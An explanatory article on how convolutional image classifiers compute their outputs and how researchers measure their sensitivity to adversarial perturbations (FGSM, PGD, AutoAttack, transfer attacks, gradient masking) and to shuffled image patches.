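# How convolutional image classifiers respond to adversarial perturbations and shuffled patches

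## What a convolutional classifier computes, and two ways it fails

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "fire truck" or "Siberian husky". A convolutional neural network is a classifier that scans the picture with layers of small filters, which it learns from labelled examples. Convolutional networks dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020, according to the Stanford lecture slides *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025).

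Convolutional image classifiers make some mistakes that people do not. A change too small for a person to notice can turn a network's correct answer into a wrong one. Yet the same network may keep its answer when someone cuts the image into squares and shuffles them, which breaks up the object. Knowing what the network computes makes both behaviours easier to understand.

### From pixels to features

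A digital colour image is an array of numbers with a height, a width and three colour channels. Many of the networks discussed here take images of 224 by 224 pixels, so each image contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Image files usually store each number as an integer from 0 to 255. Researchers often rescale these to between 0 and 1, which makes the smallest step in brightness 1/255.

Most of the experiments use two collections of labelled images, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. ImageNet, in its usual form, has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, many of them breeds of dog. CIFAR-10 has thumbnails of 32 by 32 pixels (3,072 numbers each) in ten classes such as cat, truck and airplane. Its small size makes it practical to run experiments that need a lot of computation.

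The simplest neural network would put all of an image's numbers in one row and give each its own weight, which discards the information about which pixels are neighbours. A convolutional layer keeps the layout. In an example from Li and colleagues, the layer uses a filter 5 pixels high, 5 wide and 3 channels deep, which has 75 weights and one added constant. The layer places the filter over a corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds the products and the constant. The result is a single number, which is large where the image resembles the pattern in the filter. The layer then slides the filter along by one pixel and repeats the calculation. The filter fits in 28 by 28 positions on a 32 by 32 image, so the output is a 28 by 28 grid, called an activation map. Six filters produce six maps, which the next layer treats as a new image with six channels.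 Between layers, the network usually replaces every negative number with zero, because without a step like this the layers together would reduce to a single weighted sum.

After training adjusts the weights, first-layer filters often respond to edges at particular angles and to colour contrasts, while deeper layers tend to respond to larger structures such as eyes or letters.

Each filter applies the same weights everywhere, so shifting the image shifts the activation map by a corresponding amount and, except near the border, leaves it otherwise unchanged. This property, called translation equivariance, also matters for shuffled images. A square of fur moved from the left of the picture to the right produces the same first-layer responses in its new place, except along the cut edges, where the filter covers parts of two patches that were not adjacent in the original image.

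Most networks also shrink their maps progressively. One way is pooling, which *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) describes as summarising subregions of a map by a function such as the average or the maximum. If a 2 by 2 block of a map holds the values 1, 1, 5 and 6, max pooling keeps only the 6. The result is the same wherever the 6 was in the block, so pooling makes the network slightly less sensitive to small shifts.

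### How much of the image one unit can use

Each number in an activation map is the output of one unit, and the unit's receptive field is the region of the input image that can affect that output. With 3 by 3 filters that move one pixel at a time, a unit in the first layer depends on a region 3 pixels wide. A unit in the second layer takes input from a 3 by 3 block of first-layer units, whose regions overlap and together span 5 pixels. Every further layer adds one pixel on each side, so a unit in layer n has a receptive field 1 + 2n pixels wide. At that rate, a network would need 112 layers before one unit could depend on the full width of a 224-pixel image.

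Real networks get there sooner because they shrink their maps. The stride of a layer is the distance its filter moves at each step. After a layer with stride 2, neighbouring units lie two pixels apart in the original image, and every later filter covers twice the ground. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the general formula for L layers with filter widths k and strides s:

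r = 1 + Σ (kₗ − 1) × (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₗ₋₁), summed over l = 1 to L

After a 3 by 3 convolution, 2 by 2 pooling with stride 2, and another 3 by 3 convolution, a unit's receptive field is 1 + 2 + 1 + 4 = 8 pixels wide. For the last convolutional features of VGG-16, a 2014 network, the width is 212 pixels. For ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that is standard in this literature, it is 483 pixels, more than twice the width of the image. The architecture of ResNet-50 therefore allows its late units to depend on how the parts of a whole object fit together.

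The receptive field is only an upper limit on what a unit can use, and the unit may make little use of the outer parts. A pixel at the centre can influence the unit along many paths through the layers, but a pixel at the rim has very few. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved that in many cases the influence falls off from the centre like a bell curve. The width of that curve grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the full receptive field grows in proportion to the number of layers. In their simplest case, where all weights are equal, the standard deviation for n layers of k × k filters is √(n(k² − 1)/12). For the imaginary stack of 112 layers with 3 × 3 filters, this is about 9 pixels in a receptive field 225 pixels wide. The curve is wider in trained networks, because shrinking the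 feature maps widens it and Luo and colleagues found that it also widens during training.

### From features to an answer

After its last convolutional layer, a ResNet-50 averages each feature map over all positions. A final layer then computes one raw score per class, called a logit, as a weighted sum of those averages. Rearranging the positions in a map doesn't change its average, so any information about the arrangement of parts must already be in the features before this step.

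The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ), summed over all classes j

Suppose a network with three classes gives a photograph of a dog the logits 5 for dog, 3 for cat and 0 for truck. Softmax converts these to probabilities of about 88%, 12% and 0.6%. The network predicts the class with the highest logit, which is always the class with the highest probability too.

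The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the others, here 5 − 3 = 2. The classifier is right if the margin is positive and wrong if it is negative. The margin is often more informative than the probability, because it may still double when the probability is close to 100% and can hardly rise.

Vision transformers, which many of the experiments include for comparison, also end in logits and softmax. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, showed that they could classify images well without convolution. A vision transformer divides the image into small squares, turns each square into a list of numbers and processes the lists much as a language model processes words. An operation called attention lets every square exchange information with every other from the first layer on, so the receptive field doesn't grow slowly from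 layer to layer as it does in a convolutional network. The design also lacks built-in translation equivariance. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023) links this to early results in which vision transformers trained on ImageNet alone scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of the same size, and caught up or pulled ahead only after training on much larger collections.

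### Small perturbations

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the first of the two failures in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. The search succeeded on every image they tried, in all the networks they studied. They called the altered images adversarial examples. AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, labelled a set of randomly chosen pictures "ostrich" after changes a viewer can barely detect. Averaged over 64 images, the typical change to a pixel value was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps.

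Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added noise so strong that a person could hardly read the digits, and a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth that size reduced accuracy to zero. The direction of a change therefore matters much more than its size. Some directions also carried over between networks. Digits altered to fool one network fooled a smaller one 20% of the time, whereas somewhat larger random noise caused the smaller network no errors. This counted against the explanation that each network has a few accidental weak spots of its own.

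The weakness remains after more than a decade of work on it. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined a CIFAR-10 network with no special defence. It labels 94.78% of ordinary test images correctly, but 0% when an attack can change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

### Shuffled patches

Patch shuffling divides an image into a k×k grid and rearranges the cells at random. *Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness* (Sietzen, Lechner and colleagues, 2021) traces its use as a test of networks to Zhang and Zhu (2019), who wanted to know how much a model depends on the global structure of an image. On a 224×224-pixel image, the cells are about 75 pixels wide in a 3×3 grid and about 37 pixels wide in a 6×6 grid.

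The idea that a classifier might do without arrangement is older than modern convolutional networks. In what computer vision borrowed from text analysis as the "bag of features", a program describes an image by counting which kinds of small local pattern occur in it and ignores where they occur. A colour histogram, which counts the pixels of each colour, is the extreme case, and shuffling an image's patches leaves it exactly as it was. Such methods worked better than one might expect, because a patch of zebra stripes is good evidence of a zebra wherever it lies. (BagNet later carried the principle over to convolutional networks.)

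Shuffled patches are unrelated to "adversarial patches". An adversarial patch is a visible sticker computed to fool particular networks. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) includes one for readers to print and advises keeping it within 20 degrees of upright. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) explains that this sticker makes several ImageNet classifiers label an image "toaster" whenever the sticker is in view, in part because a classifier must give the whole image one label and the sticker outweighs everything else. Shuffling adds no new object to the image and does not depend on the network being tested.

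### Excessive sensitivity and excessive invariance

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) defines both kinds of failure by comparing the classifier with an "oracle", which in practice means a person looking at the image. The classifier is excessively sensitive when altering the image changes its answer but not the person's, and excessively invariant when the alteration changes only the person's answer.

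The same image can be an example of both excessive sensitivity and excessive invariance, depending on the image it started from. Suppose people see a dog in a picture that a network classifies as a truck. This is excessive sensitivity if someone made the picture by slightly altering a photograph of a dog, and excessive invariance if they gradually redrew a photograph of a truck into a dog while the network still classified it as a truck.

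To show how far invariance can go, Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that they could run backwards, from output to image. Its output has as many numbers as its input. The first 1,000 are the logits, and the classifier does not use the rest. They combined the logits of one image with the unused numbers of a second image and ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second image but had exactly the logits of the first. The network was nearly as accurate as VGG19, a widely used network, with an ImageNet error rate of 29.5% against 28.7%. A search on an ordinary ResNet-152 also found images that looked like one image but had nearly the same logits as another, so the effect does not depend on the reversible design. Jacobsen and colleagues argue that part of the cause is the usual training objective, which trains a network to find enough evidence to name the class but not to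 account for the remaining evidence.

If a picture of a dog is cut into nine squares and shuffled, most people would still say "dog", and a network that gives the same label has made no error by the definition above. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) compared people with a ResNet-50 that had basic training. After 3×3 shuffling, people kept 96.5% of their original accuracy and the network kept 83%. After 6×6 shuffling, people kept 76% and the network only 28%. Convolutional networks are therefore insensitive to shuffling only for coarse grids, and even there this network tolerated it less well than people did. The network's remaining accuracy suggests that it can often classify images without relying on their overall arrangement, but does not by itself prove a mistake.

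Giving an image the same label after its patches are rearranged is certain to be a mistake only if the new arrangement shows something else. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) uses a generative model to make sets of sixteen squares that show one object in one order and a different object in another. A network that gives both arrangements the same label must be wrong about at least one of them.

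Fixing one failure can worsen the other. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found that classifiers trained to withstand every perturbation up to a fixed size were more prone to excessive invariance than classifiers without this training. Some perturbations within that size change what a picture shows, and a network that has learned to keep the same answer under all of them will also keep it when the content changes in these ways.

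## Measuring sensitivity to small adversarial perturbations

Testers measure a classifier's sensitivity to small adversarial perturbations by its robust accuracy, the percentage of images it still classifies correctly under attack. Robust accuracy can drop from 50% to almost zero if the tester changes what the attacker knows about the network, how large a perturbation the attacker may make, or which attack is run, so testers have to report all three.

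### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's architecture and weights, and can compute how the output changes with each pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker has less information. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, review more than a hundred attack methods and sort the black-box ones by what the attacker can see. Some attackers see the logits, some see only the final label, and others see neither and prepare their images on a different network, hoping they will also fool the target.

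Someone examining their own network should assume a white-box attacker, who can do everything a black-box attacker can. This attacker also knows any defence the network includes. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) withholds from the attacker only the random numbers that a randomised defence will draw at test time.

An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong label. Robust accuracy normally refers to untargeted attacks, which are easier for the attacker and therefore harder to defend against. On ImageNet, this convention counts even trivial mistakes as successful attacks, such as labelling a German shepherd as a Doberman. Athalye and colleagues therefore chose random target classes when they attacked ImageNet networks.

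### Norm and budget

A perturbation δ is a list of changes, one for each number in the image. A norm turns that list into a single size. Two norms dominate the field:

‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

If three pixel values change by −0.05, 0.05 and −0.05, the perturbation has an L∞ size of 0.05 and an L2 size of about 0.087. The budget ε is the largest size the attacker may use.

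L∞ and L2 budgets allow different kinds of change. Under an L∞ budget of 8/255, every value in the image can change by up to eight brightness steps. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the full eight steps gives an L2 size of 1.74, which exceeds the usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10 of 0.5. But under that L2 budget, an attacker can change a single value by half the brightness range, which exceeds the L∞ limit. A score under one norm therefore cannot replace a score under the other.

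Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, re-tested networks from 35 papers at perturbation budgets that are still common. The L∞ budgets are 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 4/255 on ImageNet and 0.3 on MNIST, whose digits are nearly black and white. The L2 budget on ImageNet is 3. Some papers keep pixel values on a 0 to 255 scale and write a budget of 10 where others write 10/255.

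A small increase in the allowed perturbation can sharply reduce robust accuracy. One CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's tests had a robust accuracy of 42.55% at 4/255 but only 6.36% at 8/255.

### Why robust accuracy is an upper bound

The tester attacks each test image and measures robust accuracy, the share of images that the network still classifies correctly. If a network classifies 950 of 1,000 images correctly before the attack and the attack changes 600 of those answers, its robust accuracy is 35%.

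True robust accuracy, as Salvatore and colleagues define it, is the share of images for which no perturbation within the budget produces a wrong answer. Nobody can check this directly, because if each value in a CIFAR-10 image can take 17 levels (eight steps down to eight steps up), there are about 10³⁷⁸⁰ images to try. A successful attack proves that an image is not robust, but an attack can also fail because the search was poor. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and a better attack can only lower it.

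For some networks, a mathematical proof also gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. Croce and Hein describe an MNIST network with a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. Their attacks reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so the true robust accuracy is between these two figures. Without such a proof, the tester has only the upper bound, which is closer to the true value when the attack is stronger.

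### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Most attacks use the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. For classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, written ∇loss, has one number per pixel value. If the number is positive, a small increase in that pixel value raises the loss, and if it is negative, a small decrease does.

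Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient once and moves every pixel value by the full budget in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇loss)

A linear classifier with three pixels shows the effect. Let the image be x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.6), the weights w = (2, −1, 1) and the bias −1.1. The classifier answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Here

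score = 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.6 − 1.1 = 0.1

so the answer is "cat", which is correct. The loss rises as the score falls, so the attack lowers the pixels with positive weights and raises the pixel with the negative weight. With ε = 0.05 the image becomes (0.45, 0.45, 0.55), and

score = 0.90 − 0.45 + 0.55 − 1.1 = −0.1

The answer flips to "dog". Each pixel contributes ε times the absolute value of its weight, so the score moves by 0.05 × (2 + 1 + 1) = 0.2. No other change within this L∞ budget moves it further, because the method is exact for linear classifiers. Of the eight ways to move the three pixels up or down by 0.05, only this one makes the score negative, which is why random noise is much less effective. Under an L2 budget of 0.05, the best change is proportional to the weights and moves the score by 0.05 × √6, or about 0.12, which is also enough to flip the answer.

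A deep network is not linear, and its gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the image, so one large step can miss a perturbation that would cause a misclassification. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that the single-step method was designed to be fast, not to find the best possible perturbation. Wang and colleagues report that, at 16/255, a single step made a standard ResNet-50 misclassify 49.2% of 1,000 images. Ten steps of one-tenth the size, with the gradient recomputed each time, raised this to 99.6%. Testing with only the single step would have put the network's robust accuracy at about 51%, when it was actually below 1%.

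### Many steps: projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats small steps and returns to the allowed budget after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. For the L∞ norm, one round is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇loss(xₜ)) )

where α is the step size and Π is the projection. The projection compares the new image with the original and cuts back any pixel value that has moved further than ε. It also keeps every value between 0 and 1. For the L2 norm, it shrinks the whole perturbation until its length is ε.

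In the three-pixel example with ε = 0.05 and α = 0.02, the image after one step is (0.48, 0.42, 0.58) and the score is 0.02, still "cat". After two steps the score is −0.06 and the answer is no longer "cat". A third step would move each pixel 0.06 from its starting value, so the projection brings the image back to (0.45, 0.45, 0.55), with a score of −0.1. Further steps change nothing. Without the projection, ten steps would move every pixel by 0.2 and lower the score to −0.7, but this perturbation would be four times the permitted size.

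In a deep network, the result of PGD can depend on where the search begins, so testers often run it from several random points within the budget and keep the worst result. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The final images were far apart but had very similar losses. The team conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better. This held for the networks they studied, although PGD was much less effective against later defences.

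Standard networks give it none: at the usual budgets their robust accuracy is about 0%.

### AutoAttack

With PGD, the tester must choose a step size and a loss, and poor choices make a network look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size the loss soon levels off, often below the value the attack could reach, so taking many steps doesn't guarantee a strong attack. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, begins with steps of 2ε. At set checkpoints it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving. After halving, it resumes from the best image so far.

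The cross-entropy loss causes a different problem. Take a network with logits 5, 3 and 0, and multiply all its logits by 100. Every answer stays the same, but the probability of the top class is now so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy becomes zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein's alternative, the difference of logits ratio, divides the margin by the gap between the highest and the third-highest logit:

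DLR = −(margin) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

The new loss is −2/5 = −0.4 for the logits 5, 3 and 0, and −200/500 = −0.4 for the logits 500, 300 and 0. Against one published defence, Auto-PGD left 79.67% of CIFAR-10 images correctly classified with cross-entropy, and 41.16% with a targeted version of the new loss.

AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss.
- Auto-PGD with the targeted difference of logits ratio, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest logits.
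- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer.
- Square Attack, a random search that sees only the network's scores and uses no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if the network still classifies it correctly under all four attacks. The variety matters because each attack can fail badly on some network. Against one defence, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 89.48% of images correctly classified, Square Attack left 35.82%, and the targeted version of Auto-PGD left none. Against another, FAB fooled the network on no images, while Square Attack cut accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%.

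Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks and obtained a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. For the exception, the original figure was 0.03 points lower and came from a search with 180 restarts, which took far more computation than AutoAttack.

AutoAttack became the common standard for measuring robustness because of that record and because it needs no tuning. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and diverse attacks. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the field's reference benchmark. Croce and Hein recommended it only as a minimal test for new defences.

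### One perturbation for many images

The attacks so far compute a new perturbation for every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single pattern that changes the label a network gives to most images. Their algorithm starts with an empty pattern and goes through a set of training images. Whenever the current pattern doesn't change an image's label, the algorithm computes the smallest addition that would change it, adds this to the pattern and projects the result back into the budget. It makes several passes through the set, until the pattern changes the labels of a large enough share of the images.

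"Universal adversarial perturbations" built each pattern from 10,000 images and tested it on the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. With an L∞ budget of 10 on the 0–255 scale, the patterns changed the predicted labels of 77.8% of images for VGG-19, 84.0% for ResNet-152 and 93.7% for VGG-F, a smaller network. These figures count any change of label, even when the original prediction was wrong, so subtracting them from 100% does not give robust accuracy. Even a pattern built from 500 images, one for every two classes, changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels. The networks mostly assigned the altered images to a few "dominant" classes.

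Many universal perturbations have visible stripes and ripples. They resemble Gabor noise, a pattern that computer graphics uses to draw textures and that anyone can generate without access to a network. Its building block is a patch of parallel stripes that fades out from the centre:

g(x, y) = κ · exp(−πσ²(x² + y²)) · cos(2πλ(x cos ω + y sin ω))

Here κ sets the strength, σ the spread, λ the spacing of the stripes and ω their angle. The noise is the sum of copies of this patch at random positions. Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2019), in *Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise*, generated 1,000 such patterns with random settings and added each to 5,000 ImageNet images, with an L∞ limit of 12/256. The median pattern changed the predicted label for 55.5% of images on VGG-19, 46.8% on ResNet-50 and 34.9% on Inception v3. For random noise of the same size, the medians were 21.0%,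 25.8% and 13.2%. The ten patterns that changed the most labels on VGG-19 also changed more than average on the other two networks.

Co and colleagues suspect that Gabor noise excites the early filters, many of which look like Gabor patches, but their experiment doesn't test this. It does show large differences between images, which an average can hide. For ResNet-50, a quarter of the images changed label under at most 7% of the patterns, and another quarter changed label under at least 84.6%.

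### Perturbations that transfer between networks

A perturbation transfers if it was made on one network and also fools another. Universal perturbations transfer fairly well. One that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed for VGG-19 changed between 53.6% and 73.5% of labels on each of five other networks.

When perturbations are made separately for each image, the misclassification rate depends heavily on the method. Wang and colleagues made all their altered images on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255, then tested them on other networks. The table gives the percentage of altered images that each network misclassified. ViT and Swin are vision transformers.

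| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step (fast gradient sign) | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| Ten steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 |
| OPS | 99.8 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 90.6 | 96.3 |

Ten plain gradient steps fool ResNet-50 almost every time but transfer less well to other networks than a single step, because the perturbation overfits the network that produced it. Momentum, which blends each gradient with the earlier ones, reduces this overfitting. OPS, the strongest method in the review, applies many random transformations and perturbations while it computes the gradient. Its success rate averaged 91.2% across all the networks and defences in the comparison.

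The last row shows that perturbations from a convolutional network can noticeably affect a vision transformer, at least at this budget, which is four times the usual one for ImageNet. A tester who used plain gradient steps might have concluded that they hardly affect it. The success rates include any images that the second network would have misclassified without a perturbation. Wang and colleagues add that several newer methods do no better than older ones that the newer methods' inventors had left out of their comparisons.

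### Masked gradients

A gradient attack fails to find a nearby adversarial example if the gradient doesn't point towards it. This problem, called gradient masking, produces a high measured robust accuracy without making the network more robust.

Athalye and colleagues describe three ways in which defences obscure the gradients that attacks use. Some defences include an operation that has no useful gradient, such as rounding pixel values. Some add randomness, so that each gradient reflects only one random draw. Others pass the image through so many repeated computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

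An attacker can work around each of these problems. The attacker can replace the troublesome operation with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, average the gradient over many random draws, or rewrite the problem in variables that avoid the long computation. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 and found masking in seven. Using these remedies, they broke six completely and one partly.

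They also listed five warning signs:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation still fails on some images, although it could replace the image entirely.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
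- A larger budget does not lead to more successes.

These checks take little compute. If any of the signs appears, the tester should not trust the result, but a result without them may still be unreliable. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers had begun to treat a clean checklist as proof that there was no masking, although the checklist doesn't catch every case.

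Masking can also arise in undefended networks. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in a simple convolutional network and a ResNet-20 trained on voting data. The networks were often so confident that their probabilities rounded to exactly 0 and 1. On a VGG-16, the success of Auto-PGD did not rise steadily with the budget, which is one of the five signs of masking. A modified difference of logits ratio solved the problem.

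### A defence that fell from 62% to 11%

In 2024 Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called "ensemble everything everywhere". It gives a network several noisy copies of the image at different resolutions and combines predictions from many of its layers. The combining rule, CrossMax, rescales the layers' scores and takes the third-highest score for each class. The defence did well against AutoAttack. Unlimited attacks on it also produced images that looked like the target class, which many people took as a sign of real robustness.

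In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-152 networks with the published code and attacked them with perturbations of up to 8/255. The table shows the percentage of images the networks still classified correctly as the attack grew stronger. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
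|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| The same, with images made on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| The same, with gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| The same, with further tuning and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |

Plain PGD was more effective than AutoAttack, probably because the extra steps helped it handle the randomness. The largest drop on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a simple average while generating the adversarial images, then testing them on the full defence. If CrossMax had made the network robust, those images should have failed to fool it. The test used only 100 images, so each figure is uncertain by several points, but that cannot account for a 50-point drop.

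Two simple checks would have exposed the problem. The first is to plot the loss around an image. The plot was full of spikes, where a gradient search gets stuck. The second is to retrain the network's last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then run the attack. The original evaluation's attack found these examples only 60% of the time.

The first version of the re-evaluation reported a robust accuracy near zero. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) traced this to an error in the projection. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the budget from the previous round's output instead of the original image. As a result, the perturbation grew from 8/255 to 15.8/255, 23.6/255 and 30.5/255 over the first four rounds, and could reach 160/255. The figures in the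 table come from the corrected version. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the attacked images and checking them with a separate program.

With the budget enforced, Fort measured a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence, which is better than 14% but far below 48%. Fort also questioned whether every successful attack is a mistake by the network. At a lecture, most of the audience agreed with the network that an altered image of a house showed a road and an altered image of the sea showed a mountain. This informal test used two images and a short list of possible answers, but it suggests that on small images a budget of 8/255 can sometimes change what people see.

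### Attacks that do not fit the defence

An attack may also fail because it optimises the wrong objective. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines a defence that gives every real class a "dummy" partner. Training steers perturbed images of a cat towards "dummy cat", which the defence then reports as "cat". AutoAttack is designed to push the logit of the correct class below at least one other logit. The dummy partner's logit is the easiest to raise, but raising it above the correct class's logit leaves the final answer unchanged.

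Yu and colleagues wrote an attack that lowers both logits together. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the defence's robust accuracy was 58.61% under AutoAttack but 29.52% under this attack. The gradients were usable, so the remedies for gradient masking would not have been enough.

Robustness is also hard to measure for defences that first clean the image with a generative diffusion model. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), which proposes one, cites several studies in which AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of such defences. Its main tests therefore use PGD with 200 steps, averaging each gradient over 20 random draws, and it uses AutoAttack for comparison with adversarially trained networks.

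## Measuring sensitivity to shuffled patches

To measure sensitivity to shuffled patches, the tester resizes an image to the network's input size, shuffles its patches on a k×k grid and runs the network on the result. This requires no gradients or search. The score is an average over random arrangements, so it isn't meant to describe the worst case, as robust accuracy is. It depends heavily on the grid size, and less on how the tester draws the random orders and calculates the score.

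### Choosing the grid

Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, used grids of 2×2, 4×4 and 8×8. On a 224-pixel image, these leave patches 112, 56 and 28 pixels wide. If a dog's head fills half the width of the picture, a patch can hold the whole head on the coarsest grid, an ear or the muzzle on the middle one, and little more than an eye on the finest. (Grids of 3×3 and 6×6 don't divide 224 evenly, so the tester has to trim or resize the image first.)

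A grid damages large features much more than small ones. A square region w pixels wide fits inside a patch p pixels wide in (p − w + 1)² positions, and in the whole image in (224 − w + 1)² positions. The share of regions that no cut crosses is therefore

share = [k(p − w + 1) / (224 − w + 1)]²

| Grid | Patch width | Possible orders | 8-pixel regions left whole | 50-pixel regions left whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
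| 2×2 | 112 | 24 | 94% | 52% |
| 4×4 | 56 | about 2 × 10¹³ | 82% | 3% |
| 8×8 | 28 | about 10⁸⁹ | 60% | 0% |

An early unit with a receptive field 8 pixels wide still receives mostly intact input on the finest grid. A part of an object that is 50 pixels wide stays whole about half the time on a 2×2 grid and almost never on a 4×4 grid. The late units of a ResNet-50 have receptive fields 483 pixels wide, which cover several patches on every grid. But these units depend mostly on the centre of their receptive fields, so the full width doesn't predict the grid at which accuracy will fall.

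### Drawing the random orders

A random shuffle usually leaves at least one patch in its original position. Each of the n patches has a 1 in n chance of staying in place, so on average one patch does, whatever the grid size. One patch is 1/64 of the image on an 8×8 grid, but a quarter of it on a 2×2 grid.

The 2×2 grid has only 24 possible orders. Fifteen of them leave at least one patch in place, including the original order, which changes nothing. If the tester counts only images that the network classified correctly beforehand, the network will always succeed on the original order. If that order appears one time in 24, a score of 85% would be about 84.3% without it. The tester can exclude the original order, but should say so.

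The result for a single image also varies with the order of the patches, so one shuffle shows little about how a network handles that image. *ShuffleDetect* (2023) applied the same 100 orders of a 4×4 grid to 100 ImageNet photographs that ten convolutional networks had all classified correctly. On average, 34.7% of the orders changed a network's prediction, with a range from 26.4% to 44.4% across the networks. For seven of the photographs, more than 91 of the orders changed the prediction in every network.

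When a tester averages over thousands of images, one patch order per image can be enough, provided each image gets a newly drawn order. With 5,000 images and a score near 50%, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points. Using the same order for the whole test set is riskier, because any peculiarity of that order, such as leaving the sky at the top, affects every image in the same way.

### Three scores

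Zhang and Zhu report "accuracy on correctly classified images". They first select the images that the network classifies correctly and then calculate the share it still classifies correctly after shuffling. Burgert and colleagues use relative accuracy, which is accuracy on all the shuffled images divided by accuracy on all the originals. When they compare datasets with different numbers of classes, they also subtract the accuracy of guessing:

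chance-adjusted accuracy = (A_shuffled − 1/C) / (A_original − 1/C)

where C is the number of classes. This score is 0 for a network that guesses and 1 for a network that shuffling does not affect.

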